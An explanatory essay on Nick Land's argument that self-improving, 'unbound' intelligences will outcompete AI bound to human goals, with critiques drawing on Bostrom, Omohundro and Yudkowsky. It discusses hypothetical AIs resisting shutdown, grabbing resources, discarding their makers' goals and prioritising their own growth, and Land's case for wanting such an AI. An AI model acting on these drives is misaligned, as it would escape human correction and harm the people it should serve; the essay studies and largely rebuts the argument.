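# Nick Land's argument that competition will defeat Friendly AI

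## Who Nick Land is and what he was arguing against

Nick Land is an English philosopher who has argued, mostly in short blog posts from 2013 onward, that artificial intelligence will not stay in the service of human beings. Many people worry about that, but Land's reason for expecting it is unusual. We can call an intelligence bound if something other than its own improvement determines its final goals, and unbound if its only final goal is to increase its own capability. Land holds that bound intelligences will lose to unbound ones wherever the two compete. An AI built to be good for humans is bound, so if Land is right, the people trying to build one will fail in the long run, however well they do their work. He also welcomes this outcome, but whether he is right to expect it is a separate question.

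### Career and politics

Nick Land was born on 17 January 1962, according to Infobae's *Nick Land, filósofo inglés* (2026). In the 1990s he taught continental philosophy at the University of Warwick and led its Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of students, artists and theorists who mixed French philosophy with science fiction, rave music and cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. Two of his texts from those years are still quoted. In the 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. In "Meltdown", a 1994 talk, he announced that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The journalist Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, summarizes the underlying belief as "capitalism is AI". Land meant fairly literally that trade and technology feed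 each other in a loop that nobody directs and that is heading toward thinking machines.

Land left Warwick in 1998 after a breakdown. He reappeared in Shanghai in the early 2000s as a journalist and editor of travel guides, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), the reprint of a New Yorker profile. La Verità's *Per salvare l’Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza* traces the last stage of a large political shift to his blog Urban Future, where in late 2011 he was blaming Keynesian economic policy for the West's stagnation. From March 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment* in instalments. That essay gave a philosophical grounding to neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of bloggers whose central figure was the software developer Curtis Yarvin. Land's posts on AI appeared on another blog, Outside in, and a later book,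 *Xenosystems*, collects many of them.

Land is a far-right neoreactionary who wants small states run like companies by unelected executives. He accepts the label Social Darwinist and defends what he calls "race realism", the claim that ethnic groups differ in their average traits. Of these views, only Social Darwinism matters much to his argument about AI, so rejecting the others does not refute it. By Social Darwinism, Land means that no part of human life, including our values, is exempt from natural selection.

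Land was long known chiefly as the source of accelerationism, a word the critic Benjamin Noys coined disapprovingly for the idea that the way past capitalism is to speed it up. In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) called Land the key figure in the revival of such ideas, but it was mostly theorists of art and politics who discussed them. When language models arrived, so did a movement of technologists who call themselves effective accelerationists and want to remove political and moral checks on technology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named Land among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimism. In October 2025, Tucker Carlson and a guest discussed Land's ideas about AI for close to half an hour before an audience of millions.

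The profile that Kritik Bakış reprinted describes a party for Land at a San Francisco mansion, his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. Many of the young people who followed him out to the fire pit said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The musician Grimes asked him whether the machines could be turned toward human ends or AI would simply eat the universe, which is roughly the question that Friendly AI is supposed to answer. Land predicted that "A.I. will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

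Land's influence on Silicon Valley is easy to overstate. In an interview that d'Ancona quotes, Land denied that his ideas had shaped it; he thinks the influence runs the other way. The philosopher Vincent Lê, in an Aeon essay quoted in Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), thinks Land's ideas have reached politics and the technology business "in distorted and partial forms". That seems right, since Andreessen expects accelerating technology to be good for people, while Land expects it to dispose of them. The number of admirers Land has at AI companies doesn't affect whether he or Andreessen has the better argument.

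### The position Land opposed

Over about half a century, several people built the view that Land set out to refute. Its oldest part is the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at all intellectual tasks would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, the new machine could do the same, and machine intelligence would rise far above the human level. People dispute how fast this would happen and whether it would stall, but Land and his opponents both take the prospect seriously.

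If it happens, a great deal depends on what the first such system is trying to do, since its makers may get no second chance to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew this conclusion in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Friendly AI is his term for an AI designed so that its goals are good for humans and stay good. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the goals good, because the system he had in mind rewrites itself, perhaps many times.

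Yudkowsky had a reason to think that an AI's goals could survive as it rewrote itself. An agent judges a proposed change to itself by its current goals. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people killed and knows the pill would lead him to kill. By the same reasoning, a Friendly AI would refuse to become an unfriendly one. This gives the agent a motive to keep its goals, but does not show that it can keep them or what it would have to give up to do so.

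The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general principle, which he called the orthogonality thesis, in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". The thesis is that a system of more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and final goals are the other, the thesis is that nearly every point on the graph is a possible mind. The idea goes back to David Hume's view that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but cannot decide what to want by reason alone.

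Bostrom's thesis implies that people hoping to build a Friendly AI can't count on a very intelligent machine turning out kind, since intelligence does not bring kindness with it. It also implies that a Friendly AI is at least possible, because if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, then benevolent goals can too. But the thesis is only about which minds could exist. It doesn't cover how hard a given mind would be to build or how that mind would fare against rivals with other goals, and Land cares about the competition with rivals.

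The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom had introduced in 2003. It is a hypothetical superintelligent system whose one final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system would have reason to harm people even without malice, because they and their planet are made of atoms that could become paperclips, and because people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. The example is meant to counter the assumption that a mind intelligent enough to take over the world would be too intelligent to want something so trivial, and hardly anyone offers it as a forecast.

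In a 2008 paper on what he called basic AI drives, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a paperclip maximiser would protect itself and gather resources, even though neither is its final goal. Some sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system can't make paperclips, cure diseases or prove theorems once someone has switched it off, so a system with any of those aims has a reason to keep running. It also has a reason to use resources efficiently and acquire more of them. These sub-goals are now commonly called Omohundro drives. They are instrumental, meaning that the system pursues them for the sake of something else, whereas it pursues its final, or terminal, goal for its own sake.

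Land accepts Omohundro's drives. In the post "Against Orthogonality" he cites them as something that "even the orthogonalists admit", then makes the much stronger claim that there are no other real purposes. He was still arguing from them in late 2025, when d'Ancona heard him on a podcast start with self-preservation and resource acquisition and move quickly on to "maximisation of cognitive ability". But Omohundro also argued that a self-improving system will try to protect its final goal from alteration, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. This is a problem for Land, because it is the one drive that would keep an intelligence bound to the goal it was given. He omits it from the passage where he lists the drives, which names only self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity.

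*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post defending Land by a writer who goes by the name lumpenspace, concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere in the space of possible minds. Lumpenspace accepts that the example shows intelligence does not guarantee human values, but objects that it also encourages readers to assume, without argument, that a crude goal would remain stable while the system holding it learns, reflects and competes. This criticism of the example is correct, but it does not refute Bostrom's thesis, which never claimed that goals would remain stable. It is a problem for people who hope to see a Friendly AI built and to see it last.

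### The quarrel among neoreactionaries

Land wrote many of the posts as part of an argument within neoreaction, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not his main audience. The movement included religious traditionalists, ethnic nationalists and a third group, Land's own, that put its faith in commerce and technology. One of his main opponents was Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary who had earlier worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Anissimov held that the economy should be subordinate to something beyond itself. Land replied in a 2013 post called "Monkey Business", his phrase for the ordinary concerns of our species.

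Malcolm Pollack, who disagrees with Land, explains the dispute in a 2017 blog post, *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He starts with food, which we provide as a means of preserving life. Traditionalists see the whole economy as a means too. They think capitalism exists to free people from want so that they can pursue better things, and that something has gone wrong when accumulating resources becomes the goal. Land calls this change means-ends reversal, and he regards it as the direction of modern history, which traditionalists can deplore but not undo.

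In these exchanges "orthogonalism" came to cover much more than Bostrom's thesis. Land defines the position he opposes as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it and stand above it. That describes Anissimov or a religious conservative reasonably well, but it fits Bostrom badly. Bostrom needs only the claim that an engineer could give a machine human values or any others. A person can accept that and still think human values are accidents of evolution with no authority over anything.

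Pollack more or less sees this. He thinks Land makes his opponents choose between putting God at the top of their hierarchy of ends and admitting that nothing is there. If nothing is there, he adds, he is free to choose any goals, and he might well choose the health and happiness of human societies. "Either way, though, I'm with the monkeys", he concludes. This is a good reply, because even if Land's naturalism is true and every value we have is a leftover from the struggle to reproduce, people could still want machines that serve those values. To show that they cannot have such machines, Land needs a further premise about competition, which his attack on transcendent values does not provide.

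### The state of the texts

Land's writing on this is hard to check because he made the case in scattered posts, with titles such as "Against Orthogonality", "Stupid Monsters" and "Will-to-Think", on a blog that has since gone offline. Archived copies of some posts survive. *Xenosystems* arranges its selection by theme rather than by date. Pollack dates "Monkey Business" to 2013 but gives no date for "Against Orthogonality".

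Many newcomers will instead read these posts in *Nick Land: Orthogonality*, a compendium that lumpenspace posted on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded. Lumpenspace later credited it as a strong influence on the 2026 defence. In an introductory note, lumpenspace says the aim was to make Land easier for LessWrong readers by selecting and arranging posts and cutting references to old disputes. The changes go much further than lumpenspace describes there.

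"Against Orthogonality" is the clearest case, since Pollack copied out long passages of the original. In the original, Land states without qualification that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". The compendium's version, under the same title, puts "perhaps" before the claim. Land's next sentence in the original is "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." (Hypertrophy is overgrowth; he means that everything we now want for its own sake began as a means to something else.) The closest match in the compendium is a reworded version under the title of a different post. Pollack's transcription looks accurate, because at least one later review of the printed book quotes both statements in the same words.

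Some of the compendium's rewording has affected the debate. In a post called "Hell-Baked", Land defines Social Darwinism as the claim that Darwinian processes have no limits "relative to us". The compendium changes this to no limits "that matter to us", which is a different claim and easier to attack, and one commenter attacked it. Another commenter blamed Land for weak reasoning based on prose that was partly lumpenspace's. Land may well reason badly in places, but the compendium can't show that because it is a paraphrase. Pollack's long quotations and the printed book are safer sources for Land's own words.

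## The argument, premise by premise

Land made his case against Friendly AI in passing in four posts, "Against Orthogonality", "More thought", "Stupid Monsters" and "Will-to-Think", and never set it out as a list of premises. He mixed it with two other arguments, one that any real intelligence will revise whatever goals its makers gave it, and one that we ought to want an unbound intelligence. Neither has much to do with who would win, so a reader who rejects both still has to answer the argument about competition.

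### The selection argument

The central claim comes from "Against Orthogonality". Land asserts there that an intelligence which uses itself to improve itself will outcompete an intelligence that has any other aim. He gives this a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs at least five premises:

1. Many intelligences exist and compete with one another.
2. An intelligence that applies itself to its own improvement gains capability faster than one that does not.
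3. Serving any outside end takes effort away from self-improvement.
4. The resulting advantage compounds, and in time it decides who survives.
5. Nothing stops the competition before then.

Land concludes that intelligences bound to human ends will lose to unbound ones. This is a forecast, not a claim about whether human values are good or whether a machine would come to doubt them. Land is therefore right to dismiss the common response that if he is correct, we are doomed. That may be so, but it isn't a reason to think he is wrong.

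Land mostly assumes premise 1. In "Will-to-Think" he imagines some parties choosing unlimited thought and others refusing it, which assumes that power is divided among several parties. The Social Darwinism of "Hell-Baked" gives him a general reason to expect selection everywhere, but no way to predict how many advanced AIs there will be. People who worried about Friendly AI often expected only one AI to matter, because the first to improve itself would leave any rivals far behind. Land accepts the intelligence explosion, which makes premise 1 harder for him to defend, because the faster a machine can improve itself, the less time rivals have to appear.

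Premise 2 is I. J. Good's idea, and Land has reasonable grounds for borrowing it. He seems to have explained it in a 2015 course. According to bbnotes' *Anthropol*, a summary of those lectures, a machine could read its own engineering specifications, which no animal can do, and so could improve itself in a loop that grows at least exponentially. In "More thought" Land compares this to the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation. But premise 2 applies to both bound and unbound intelligences. Being smarter helps with almost any goal, as Omohundro had pointed out, so a Friendly AI would also improve itself to help people better.

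Premise 3 has to distinguish Friendly AI from its competitors, and Land comes closer to giving his own argument for it than for any other premise. According to the lecture summary, he pointed out that a paperclip maximiser does not become more intelligent by making paperclips. It could have spent that time getting smarter, and so could an AI that spends an hour keeping someone's grandmother company.

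This shows that acting on an outside goal takes effort, but not that merely having one does. A sensible paperclip maximiser would put off making paperclips while it still had dangerous rivals, and would meanwhile do more or less what an unbound intelligence would do. Probably the most important open question about Land's argument is how much of a disadvantage an outside goal would be to a system that waits in this way, and these posts don't address it.

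An example with invented numbers illustrates premise 4. Suppose two AIs start out equal. The unbound one doubles its capability every year. The bound one spends a tenth of its effort on people, so it grows at nine-tenths of that rate. The unbound AI is twice as capable after ten years and about a thousand times as capable after a hundred. In general, if the bound AI gives up a fraction *s* of its growth rate, its rival's lead after *t* years is a factor of 2 to the power *st*. For any *s* above zero, this factor grows without limit.

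So Land's argument doesn't require human ends to slow an AI down much, but it does require growth to continue for a long time. If there is a ceiling on useful capability, the slower AI eventually reaches it too, and the gap closes. A bound AI that began a thousand times more capable than its rival would, on the same numbers, stay ahead for about a century, which would give it a long time to act against the rival. An AI that is outgrown could also survive, as bacteria have alongside far more intelligent organisms for hundreds of millions of years. The second half of premise 4 says that the advantage decides who survives. To support that, Land needs a reason why the winners would leave the losers nothing to live on, and he doesn't give one in these posts.

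Land also doesn't argue for premise 5. A world government, or a single AI that no rival could challenge, might end the competition before it defeated Friendly AI. His view that Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us implies that no such arrangement will last, but this just restates the premise.

The five premises also don't explain where an unbound intelligence would come from, and Land needs an explanation because competition can only select from the competitors that exist. If every AI in the world were bound to some outside end, the premises would imply that the AIs whose ends took the fewest resources to pursue would do best. No unbound intelligence would win, because there would be none. Land's other arguments help him here, even if they fail to establish what he intended, because each suggests a possible source.

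### Whether a real intelligence would keep a stupid goal

In "Stupid Monsters", Land doubts that anything like a paperclip maximiser could exist, for a reason that does not depend on rivals. He says that thinking happens only when something drives it, so any intelligence must have a drive to think, which he calls the will-to-think. He adds that an advanced intelligence also works on itself and will eventually think about its own motives. Once we understand this, Land says, the idea that its deepest motive could be an order from outside becomes "simply laughable". "More thought" gives a shorter version of the argument, in which intelligence "has to be a value for itself" and a slave is not fully an intelligence.

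If this reflection argument worked, it would establish more than the selection argument does, because even an AI with no rivals would abandon its human goals. A permanent monopoly would answer only the selection argument. If engineers learned to build AIs with stable goals, that would answer the reflection argument, but those AIs might still lose to rivals.

The early steps are fairly safe, and Bostrom grants something close to them when he says that minds able to modify themselves may face extra constraints. His example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which presumably wouldn't stay intelligent for long. So an intelligence that lasts must in some sense want to be intelligent.

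A mind that wants to think can still want something else for its own sake. For example, it can want to think because thinking gets it more paperclips. When it reflects on its goal, it will judge any change by how many paperclips would result, just as Gandhi judged the pill by his existing values. Omohundro (2008) allowed for some exceptional systems that would want to change their goals, but Land needs to give a reason to think that advanced AIs will be among them.

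Land left the drive to protect one's goals off his list in "Against Orthogonality", but he probably wasn't hiding it, since his list matches the four drives in Omohundro (2007), an earlier paper. He had added the drive by 2015, though mentioning it does not answer the objection it raises to his argument. According to bbnotes, the lectures count the protection of goals among the basic drives and explain it with Yudkowsky's story of Gandhi and the murder pill.

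In "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that programmers will not be able to bind a mind far beyond ours to an outside purpose, because neither evolution nor Moses could do this with human minds. Natural selection shaped human beings to spread their genes, but they invented contraception. People also broke the commandments that Moses laid down.

Evolution is a good example, and Yudkowsky uses it too, but as evidence for a different conclusion, that it is hard to give a mind the goal you intend. Evolution never gave our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, since they had no idea what genes were. It gave them appetites, such as hunger and lust, that tended to spread genes in the conditions of the time. People who use contraception never had spreading their genes as a final goal, so they have not reflected on that goal and discarded it. Human history therefore supports the claim that makers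 often fail to install the goals they want, but it gives much less support to the claim that a mind will discard a goal once it has been installed.

As further biological evidence, Land notes that large, independent brains appeared only in the last few million years. He takes their long absence as a sign that minds are very hard to enslave, so evolution selected against those capable of revolt. A more ordinary explanation is that brains use a great deal of energy, and for most animals the benefits of a bigger one would not have justified the extra energy. Extra brainpower is also less useful to an animal that can't learn much from others of its kind, because it has to work everything out alone. Land would have to rule out this explanation before using the fossil record as evidence about slavery.

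In the lectures, Land argued for the same conclusion more abstractly. As bbnotes summarizes it, he wanted to apply the mathematician Georg Cantor's diagonal argument to the orthogonality thesis. Cantor imagined a list that was supposed to contain every number of a certain kind, then built a number that differed from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so that it could not be on the list. Bostrom's graph is supposed to have a place for every possible mind. Land suggested that the will-to-think has no place on it, because it is both a kind of thinking and a kind of wanting.

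The idea is clever, but it is only an analogy. Cantor proved that his new number was missing from his list, whereas the will-to-think seems to have a place on Bostrom's graph, since wanting to think more is a possible final goal and a mind could have it at many levels of intelligence. Land has found an empty region elsewhere on the graph, for highly intelligent minds with no inclination to think, but Bostrom can give up that region because he doesn't need it.

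A better version of the reflection argument starts from the concepts a mind uses to frame its goals. Suppose someone's deepest wish is to keep her soul pure, and she comes to believe that there are no souls. She has to decide what, if anything, her wish was really about, and she may not be able to tell from the wish itself. An AI that learns far more than we know may face this often, and may need to reinterpret a goal stated in terms of "people" or "happiness" each time. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants the goals of a Friendly AI to stay good, because it is a reason to expect goals to change as intelligence grows. But Land needs them all to end up at intelligence optimisation, and this argument gives no reason to expect them to change into the same thing.

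### Gandhi and the other pill

In "Will-to-Think" Land complains that Yudkowsky's story is too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do to him. Land proposes a different pill that will make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may change what he wants, perhaps radically, in ways he can't anticipate. Gandhi can't work out beforehand whether the changes would be for the better, because only someone who has already taken the pill could follow the reasoning.

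This improves on the original argument because a self-improving AI would rarely face an obvious choice to become evil. It would constantly face chances to become more intelligent, with side effects on its goals that it was not yet intelligent enough to predict. An AI protecting its goals should refuse changes that it can see are bad, but it is much less clear what it should do when it can't tell.

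Land thinks there are only two answers, and that the choice between them depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence". Gandhi should take the pill if there isn't and refuse it if there is. But Land says the second position contradicts itself, because Gandhi would have to think to defend it, and so would rely on the intelligence he declines to put first. Land adds that by agreeing to think the matter over, we have already decided it.

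There are at least three problems with this. The first is that Gandhi has more than two options. He could ask for a smaller dose, look for another way to become more intelligent that was less likely to disturb his values, or spend a few years studying how values change before deciding. People who work on Friendly AI are largely looking for options like these. They may not find any that work, but Land can't show that by leaving such options out.

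"Trust" also has two meanings here. Gandhi may trust intelligence completely as a guide to what is true without trusting it as a guide to what to want. He can use his own reason to conclude that the more intelligent mind that wakes up after the pill might not share his aims, and refuse the pill on those grounds, without contradicting himself or holding a low opinion of intelligence.

Finally, thinking about a question does not commit anyone to becoming as intelligent as possible, whatever they must give up for it. Gandhi can use the intelligence he already has to reason about whether to take the pill, and conclude that he shouldn't.

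Land may half see that his opponents won't accept the argument, because at this point he changes the question. He says that some people will place another authority above thought, and that there is no use asking them why they think so. Argument can do no more, and the remaining question is practical: "Who's going to win?" The post then moves from what Gandhi should choose to the selection argument, which is about what happens to those who choose differently. Land had prepared for this a little earlier, when he called refusal both self-contradictory and "actually (historically) unsustainable". He presents these as one objection, though the first is a claim about logic and the second is a forecast.

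Land doesn't claim that the answer is obvious, but he does claim that only the side committed to thinking can think the problem through without undermining itself. Even if that were true, it would not settle who wins, since plenty of people with indefensible views have beaten people with coherent ones. The Gandhi who refuses can still think as hard as anyone about engineering, strategy and war, and holds back only where more thinking would put his values at risk. So the issue is again the one in premise 3, which is how much this one limit would weaken an intelligence competing against one with no limits.

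The pill does support Land's argument in another way. If a thousand Gandhis were each offered it, most would refuse. The few who accepted would become far more capable, and their new values could be almost anything, since nobody could predict the side effects. If a stronger pill were then offered every year, some of these Gandhis would stop because they had acquired values they wanted to protect, while others would keep accepting. After many rounds, the most capable Gandhis would be those who never valued anything enough to refuse a pill for it. They would be unbound intelligences, or nearly so, even though nobody intended to create them.

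Land does not put it this way, but it seems to be the best use of his example. It fills the gap left by the five premises by explaining how unbound intelligences could arise in a world that began with none. It also relies on premises 1, 4 and 5 again, since there must be many Gandhis, they must keep being offered the pills, and those who refuse must be unable to stop the others even while refusers are the majority.

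### Why Land thinks we should want it

"Will-to-Think" ends with Land's conclusion that what we really want is Pythia, his name for a superintelligence that serves no outside purpose. The original Pythia was the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia", he writes. His reasoning is roughly that a superior mind would be better at solving any problem we have, so our first priority should be to create superior minds.

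The conclusion doesn't follow. Pollack explains instrumental goals with the example that if he wants to drive to Akron, he has to get a car. It would be odd to say that the car is what he really wanted, and a car that went somewhere else would be no use to him. Similarly, a superior mind is useful for solving our problems only if it works on them, and an unbound intelligence, by definition, works on its own improvement. If Land's premise about superior minds is a reason to build anything, it is a reason to build a Friendly AI.

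Land was replying to Nyan, another neoreactionary blogger, who had treated whether an unrestrained intelligence explosion is possible, feasible, or desirable as three separate questions. Land answered that these questions differ only on the surface. He argued that the will-to-think is a kind of desire, and that if it "cannot make itself wanted" then it can't come into being.

Land has a point that whether people want an AI system affects whether they build it. But people can want things that aren't worth wanting, as when a smoker who is trying to quit still wants a cigarette. Even if people wanted Pythia enough to build it, that wouldn't settle Nyan's question about whether it is desirable.

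A commenter on Pollack's post offered a more self-interested reason for moving from the forecast to the recommendation. As the commenter reads Land, intelligence survives, so even people who do not care about maximising it would do well to favour it. This might be sensible advice if the winning side rewarded its supporters, but an unbound intelligence has no reason to do so. Someone who cares about human beings and expects such an intelligence to win has reason to be alarmed or to try to prevent it, but no obvious reason to support it.

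A person can accept Land's forecast that unbound intelligence will win and still think this would be a disaster. Readers who share his enthusiasm often treat the forecast and the recommendation as inseparable, as do many who find him repellent. But neither Land's delight at the prospect nor other people's fear of it is evidence about whether the forecast is correct.

### Final values as overgrown means

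Land bases all of this on the claim that nature has never produced a terminal value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. If he is right, nobody has ever seen a final goal that did not begin as a means to something else, and a plan to install one in a machine looks naive. Pollack, who rejects most of Land's conclusions, calls this claim plausible. On a naturalistic view, he says, altruism, honour, love and the rest took hold because they helped our ancestors to pass on their genes, and we feel them as ends in themselves because feeling them that way had this effect.

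A value can be called instrumental because someone wanted the thing as a means to something else, or only because the value was useful. Money is a clear case of a means that can turn into an end. A miser starts out wanting money for what it buys and finishes by wanting it for itself. A baby's liking for sweet things is instrumental only in the second sense. It was useful to the baby's genes, but the baby never wanted sugar as a means to anything, and evolution has no goals of its own. Most of the values on Pollack's list are like the taste for sugar, in that no one first held them as means and later mistook them for ends.

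Even if every value began as a means, that wouldn't tell us what its holder pursues now. A mother's love for her child may exist because it helped genes to survive, but she would go on loving the child if you explained the biology to her. She would not conclude that she had really been after gene replication, or that she ought to pursue it now. In the same way, a machine might come to care about people because training rewarded caring, without reward being what it pursues.

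Land contradicts himself on this point. He says that Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes, but in the next sentence he says that exaggeration is how nature generates terminal values, which grants that nature does generate them. If the love of music is an overgrown form of something that was once useful, then people now love music for its own sake, and that is a real purpose other than self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition or creativity in Omohundro's sense. Humans have many such purposes, and some have lasted for thousands of years under competition, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a machine with purposes of that kind.

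It is also unclear whether Land's "never" applies to engineers. He is generalising from evolution, which had no foresight and could only favour whatever happened to be useful. Engineers have foresight and are trying to specify a goal directly, though they may fail. If Land replies that engineers are part of nature too, then their success would mean that nature had produced a terminal value in a new way, and his generalisation would be false.

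Most of the selection argument still holds if this claim fails, because none of the five premises depends on where a goal came from. An AI whose concern for people slows its growth is at the same disadvantage whether that concern came from evolution, training, careful design or chance. Land does lose his explanation of how unbound intelligences would arise on their own, through means becoming ends. He would then have to rely on something like the repeated pills, or on somebody building an unbound intelligence by accident or on purpose. One would be enough if its advantage compounds and nothing stops the competition.

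## What does the selecting: Gnon and capital

Land's argument depends on something that keeps the competition going and removes the losers. He has two names for it, Gnon and capital. Gnon is reality insofar as it determines what survives, from bacteria to empires. Capital is narrower, but it matters more to the argument because we can check its mechanism.

### Gnon

The word "Gnon" came out of an exchange between neoreactionary blogs in 2013. One blogger asked who speaks for reaction, and another, Nick B. Steves, answered that nature does, or nature's God, or both. "Gnon" is the initials of "Nature or Nature's God" in reverse. The phrase adapts the American Declaration of Independence, which appeals to the laws "of Nature and of Nature's God".

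The joke was useful because neoreaction included devout Christians and atheists who agreed that a society can't ignore certain facts for long, but disagreed about where those facts came from. According to Eruditorum Press' *A Brief Magical Ritual to Neuter the Alt-Right* (2016), Land admits that the name is a stand-in, a compromise meant to put off a tedious debate about Gnon's identity. A Christian can take it to mean providence, an atheist can take it to mean physics and natural selection, and both can say that a policy won't survive Gnon.

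Land made the idea more abstract. In "The Cult of Gnon", he wrote that "Gnon is no less than reality, whatever else is believed". niplav's *rationalist gods* lists this line alongside passages on Moloch and Cthulhu, monsters whose names bloggers also use for impersonal forces. In "Simulated Gnon-Theology", Land reasons about Gnon much as a theologian would, but without committing himself to a god. He likes the name because it lets people draw conclusions about reality before they have settled their doctrine.

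Gnon is a filter and has no wishes, just as a sieve holds back large stones without preferring small ones. When neoreactionaries write that Gnon punishes a society, they mean only that the society did something that made it less likely to last. One commenter on Pollack's post thought Gnon's will was a purpose from outside the mind, and found it odd that someone who had written so much about Gnon should deny that such purposes are possible. Pollack answered that a mindless process of evolution is different from a purpose standing above nature. Land has to mean the mindless process, because a Gnon with wishes would be an authority above intelligence, and for all we know it might wish human beings well.

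The filter also has no limits relative to us, if the Social Darwinism of "Hell-Baked" is right.

This makes Gnon hard to dispute but nearly useless as a premise. If Gnon is whatever decides what survives, then Gnon favours the survivors by definition, and that would be just as true if Friendly AI won. A reader makes a similar point in a comment on *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, a 2026 interview by the philosopher Vincent Lê. The reader compares an economy to a fitness landscape, the biologist's map of which traits survive and which die out, and adds that political reactions against capitalism arise from that landscape as much as libertarian ones do. Welfare states have lasted for over a century, so they have survived selection too. To argue from Gnon to the defeat of Friendly AI, Land has to say what survival depends on, and his answer is capital.

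### How a means becomes an end

Anissimov wanted the economy to serve something beyond itself. Land answered in "Monkey Business" that means-ends reversal had already made accumulation the economy's governing purpose. Lê explains how this reversal works among firms, and Land endorses the explanation almost completely.

Two hypothetical cloth mills each spend £10 to make a roll of cloth and sell it for £11. One owner spends her profit on a country house. The other buys better looms, and his costs fall by 5% a year. After four years a roll costs him about £8.15. He can then charge £9 and still make money, while his rival, who still spends £10, has to match his price and lose £1 on every roll. She must buy better looms or close the mill. Even if she catches up, both must keep improving their mills, because either could pull ahead again.

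Neither owner needs to care about looms for their own sake. The second may want a country house just as much as the first does. But while the competition lasts, he has to put off buying one, because a rival may be spending the same money on looms. Someone who watched the mills for a century without knowing what the owners wanted might conclude that the purpose of selling cloth was to pay for better looms. Improving the means has become the end, in the sense that the system's behaviour serves it.

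Land's general claim that all final values began as means to something else fits poorly with examples like a baby's taste for sugar, but it fits firms better. Someone first wanted looms as a means, and competition can keep that person buying them after the original purpose has been forgotten.

Lê adds that competition also determines which improvements are genuine. Firms bet on different technologies, and the results appear in the market as lower costs, cheaper goods and higher profits. He thinks Bostrom and Omohundro came close to this idea when they described sub-goals that help with almost any final goal. But he thinks they missed both that competition is the best way to pursue those sub-goals and that the sub-goals were the real goal all along. The second point is Land's old claim about Omohundro drives, and the case of the mills doesn't support it. An owner who wants a house may have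 to behave like one who wants only looms, but that doesn't show that he wants only looms. If the pressure ever lifted, the difference would quickly become visible.

### Capitalism as an AI already under way

If an economy's goal in practice is to improve its own means, then it has something like the goal of an unbound intelligence. To call it an intelligence, Land also has to show that it thinks, or does something close enough to thinking. For this he draws on the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, whom he described to Lê as closest to him in spirit.

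Hayek described the market as an order that nobody designed, in which prices carry information that no single person has. In his example, a tin mine closes somewhere, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing that the mine exists. In his post "What is Intelligence?", Land treats intelligence as a feedback process in which a system corrects its behaviour according to results and so builds order that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. By that standard a market has some intelligence, because firms try things, losses eliminate the failures, and the methods that remain are better than anyone could have planned.

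The market also improves machines that process information. Land sees the loop between trade and technology as an early stage of the intelligence explosion, so "capitalism is AI" is a fair summary of his view. Lê goes at least as far. In a 2023 interview he reposted as *Capitalism as Singularity*, he discusses why he thinks the technological singularity has already happened. If they are right, Yudkowsky's plan came too late. He hoped to settle the goals of the first self-improving intelligence before anyone switched it on, but Land thinks it has been running for centuries and that AI researchers work inside it.

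Lê points out that another Austrian economist, Ludwig von Mises, rejected the idea that the market is an autonomous machine. Mises accepted that markets have properties no one intends, but he held that everything in them comes down to conscious decisions by individual people. Lê sides with Hayek. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because capitalism could consist entirely of human decisions and still develop in a direction no one chose, just as drivers' decisions can produce a traffic jam that none of them wants.

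The claim that capitalism could continue without humans is a much bigger step. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on capital in Land's philosophy, argues that he tracks real and important tendencies, but that contradictions in his account give good reason to doubt capital's break from human subjects. That doubt seems right for the economy so far, in which people own the mills, work in them and buy the cloth. Machines may take over each of these roles, but if Land relies on that, he assumes the advanced AI he wants to explain.

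A reader of Lê's post raised another difficulty by asking why we should call the process intelligent at all if blind trial and error can produce complex things. Evolution made the eye without understanding optics. Someone who expects trial and error to continue should expect strange results that nobody could have predicted, but has no particular reason to expect a mind. Land uses "intelligence" for both a process that stumbles on good solutions and a mind that reasons its way to them. The forecast about Friendly AI concerns a reasoning mind, while the mills give us a process of trial and error.

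### Why politics is supposed to fail

Any government could in principle interrupt the loop by taxing the mill owner's profit and spending it on pensions. Land thinks governments can't do this indefinitely because of exit, which means leaving an arrangement instead of persuading others to change it. He applies the idea at every scale, from sects that split to regions that secede and colonists who go to Mars. *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021) examines the same idea in Land, Yarvin, the investor Peter Thiel and Patri Friedman.

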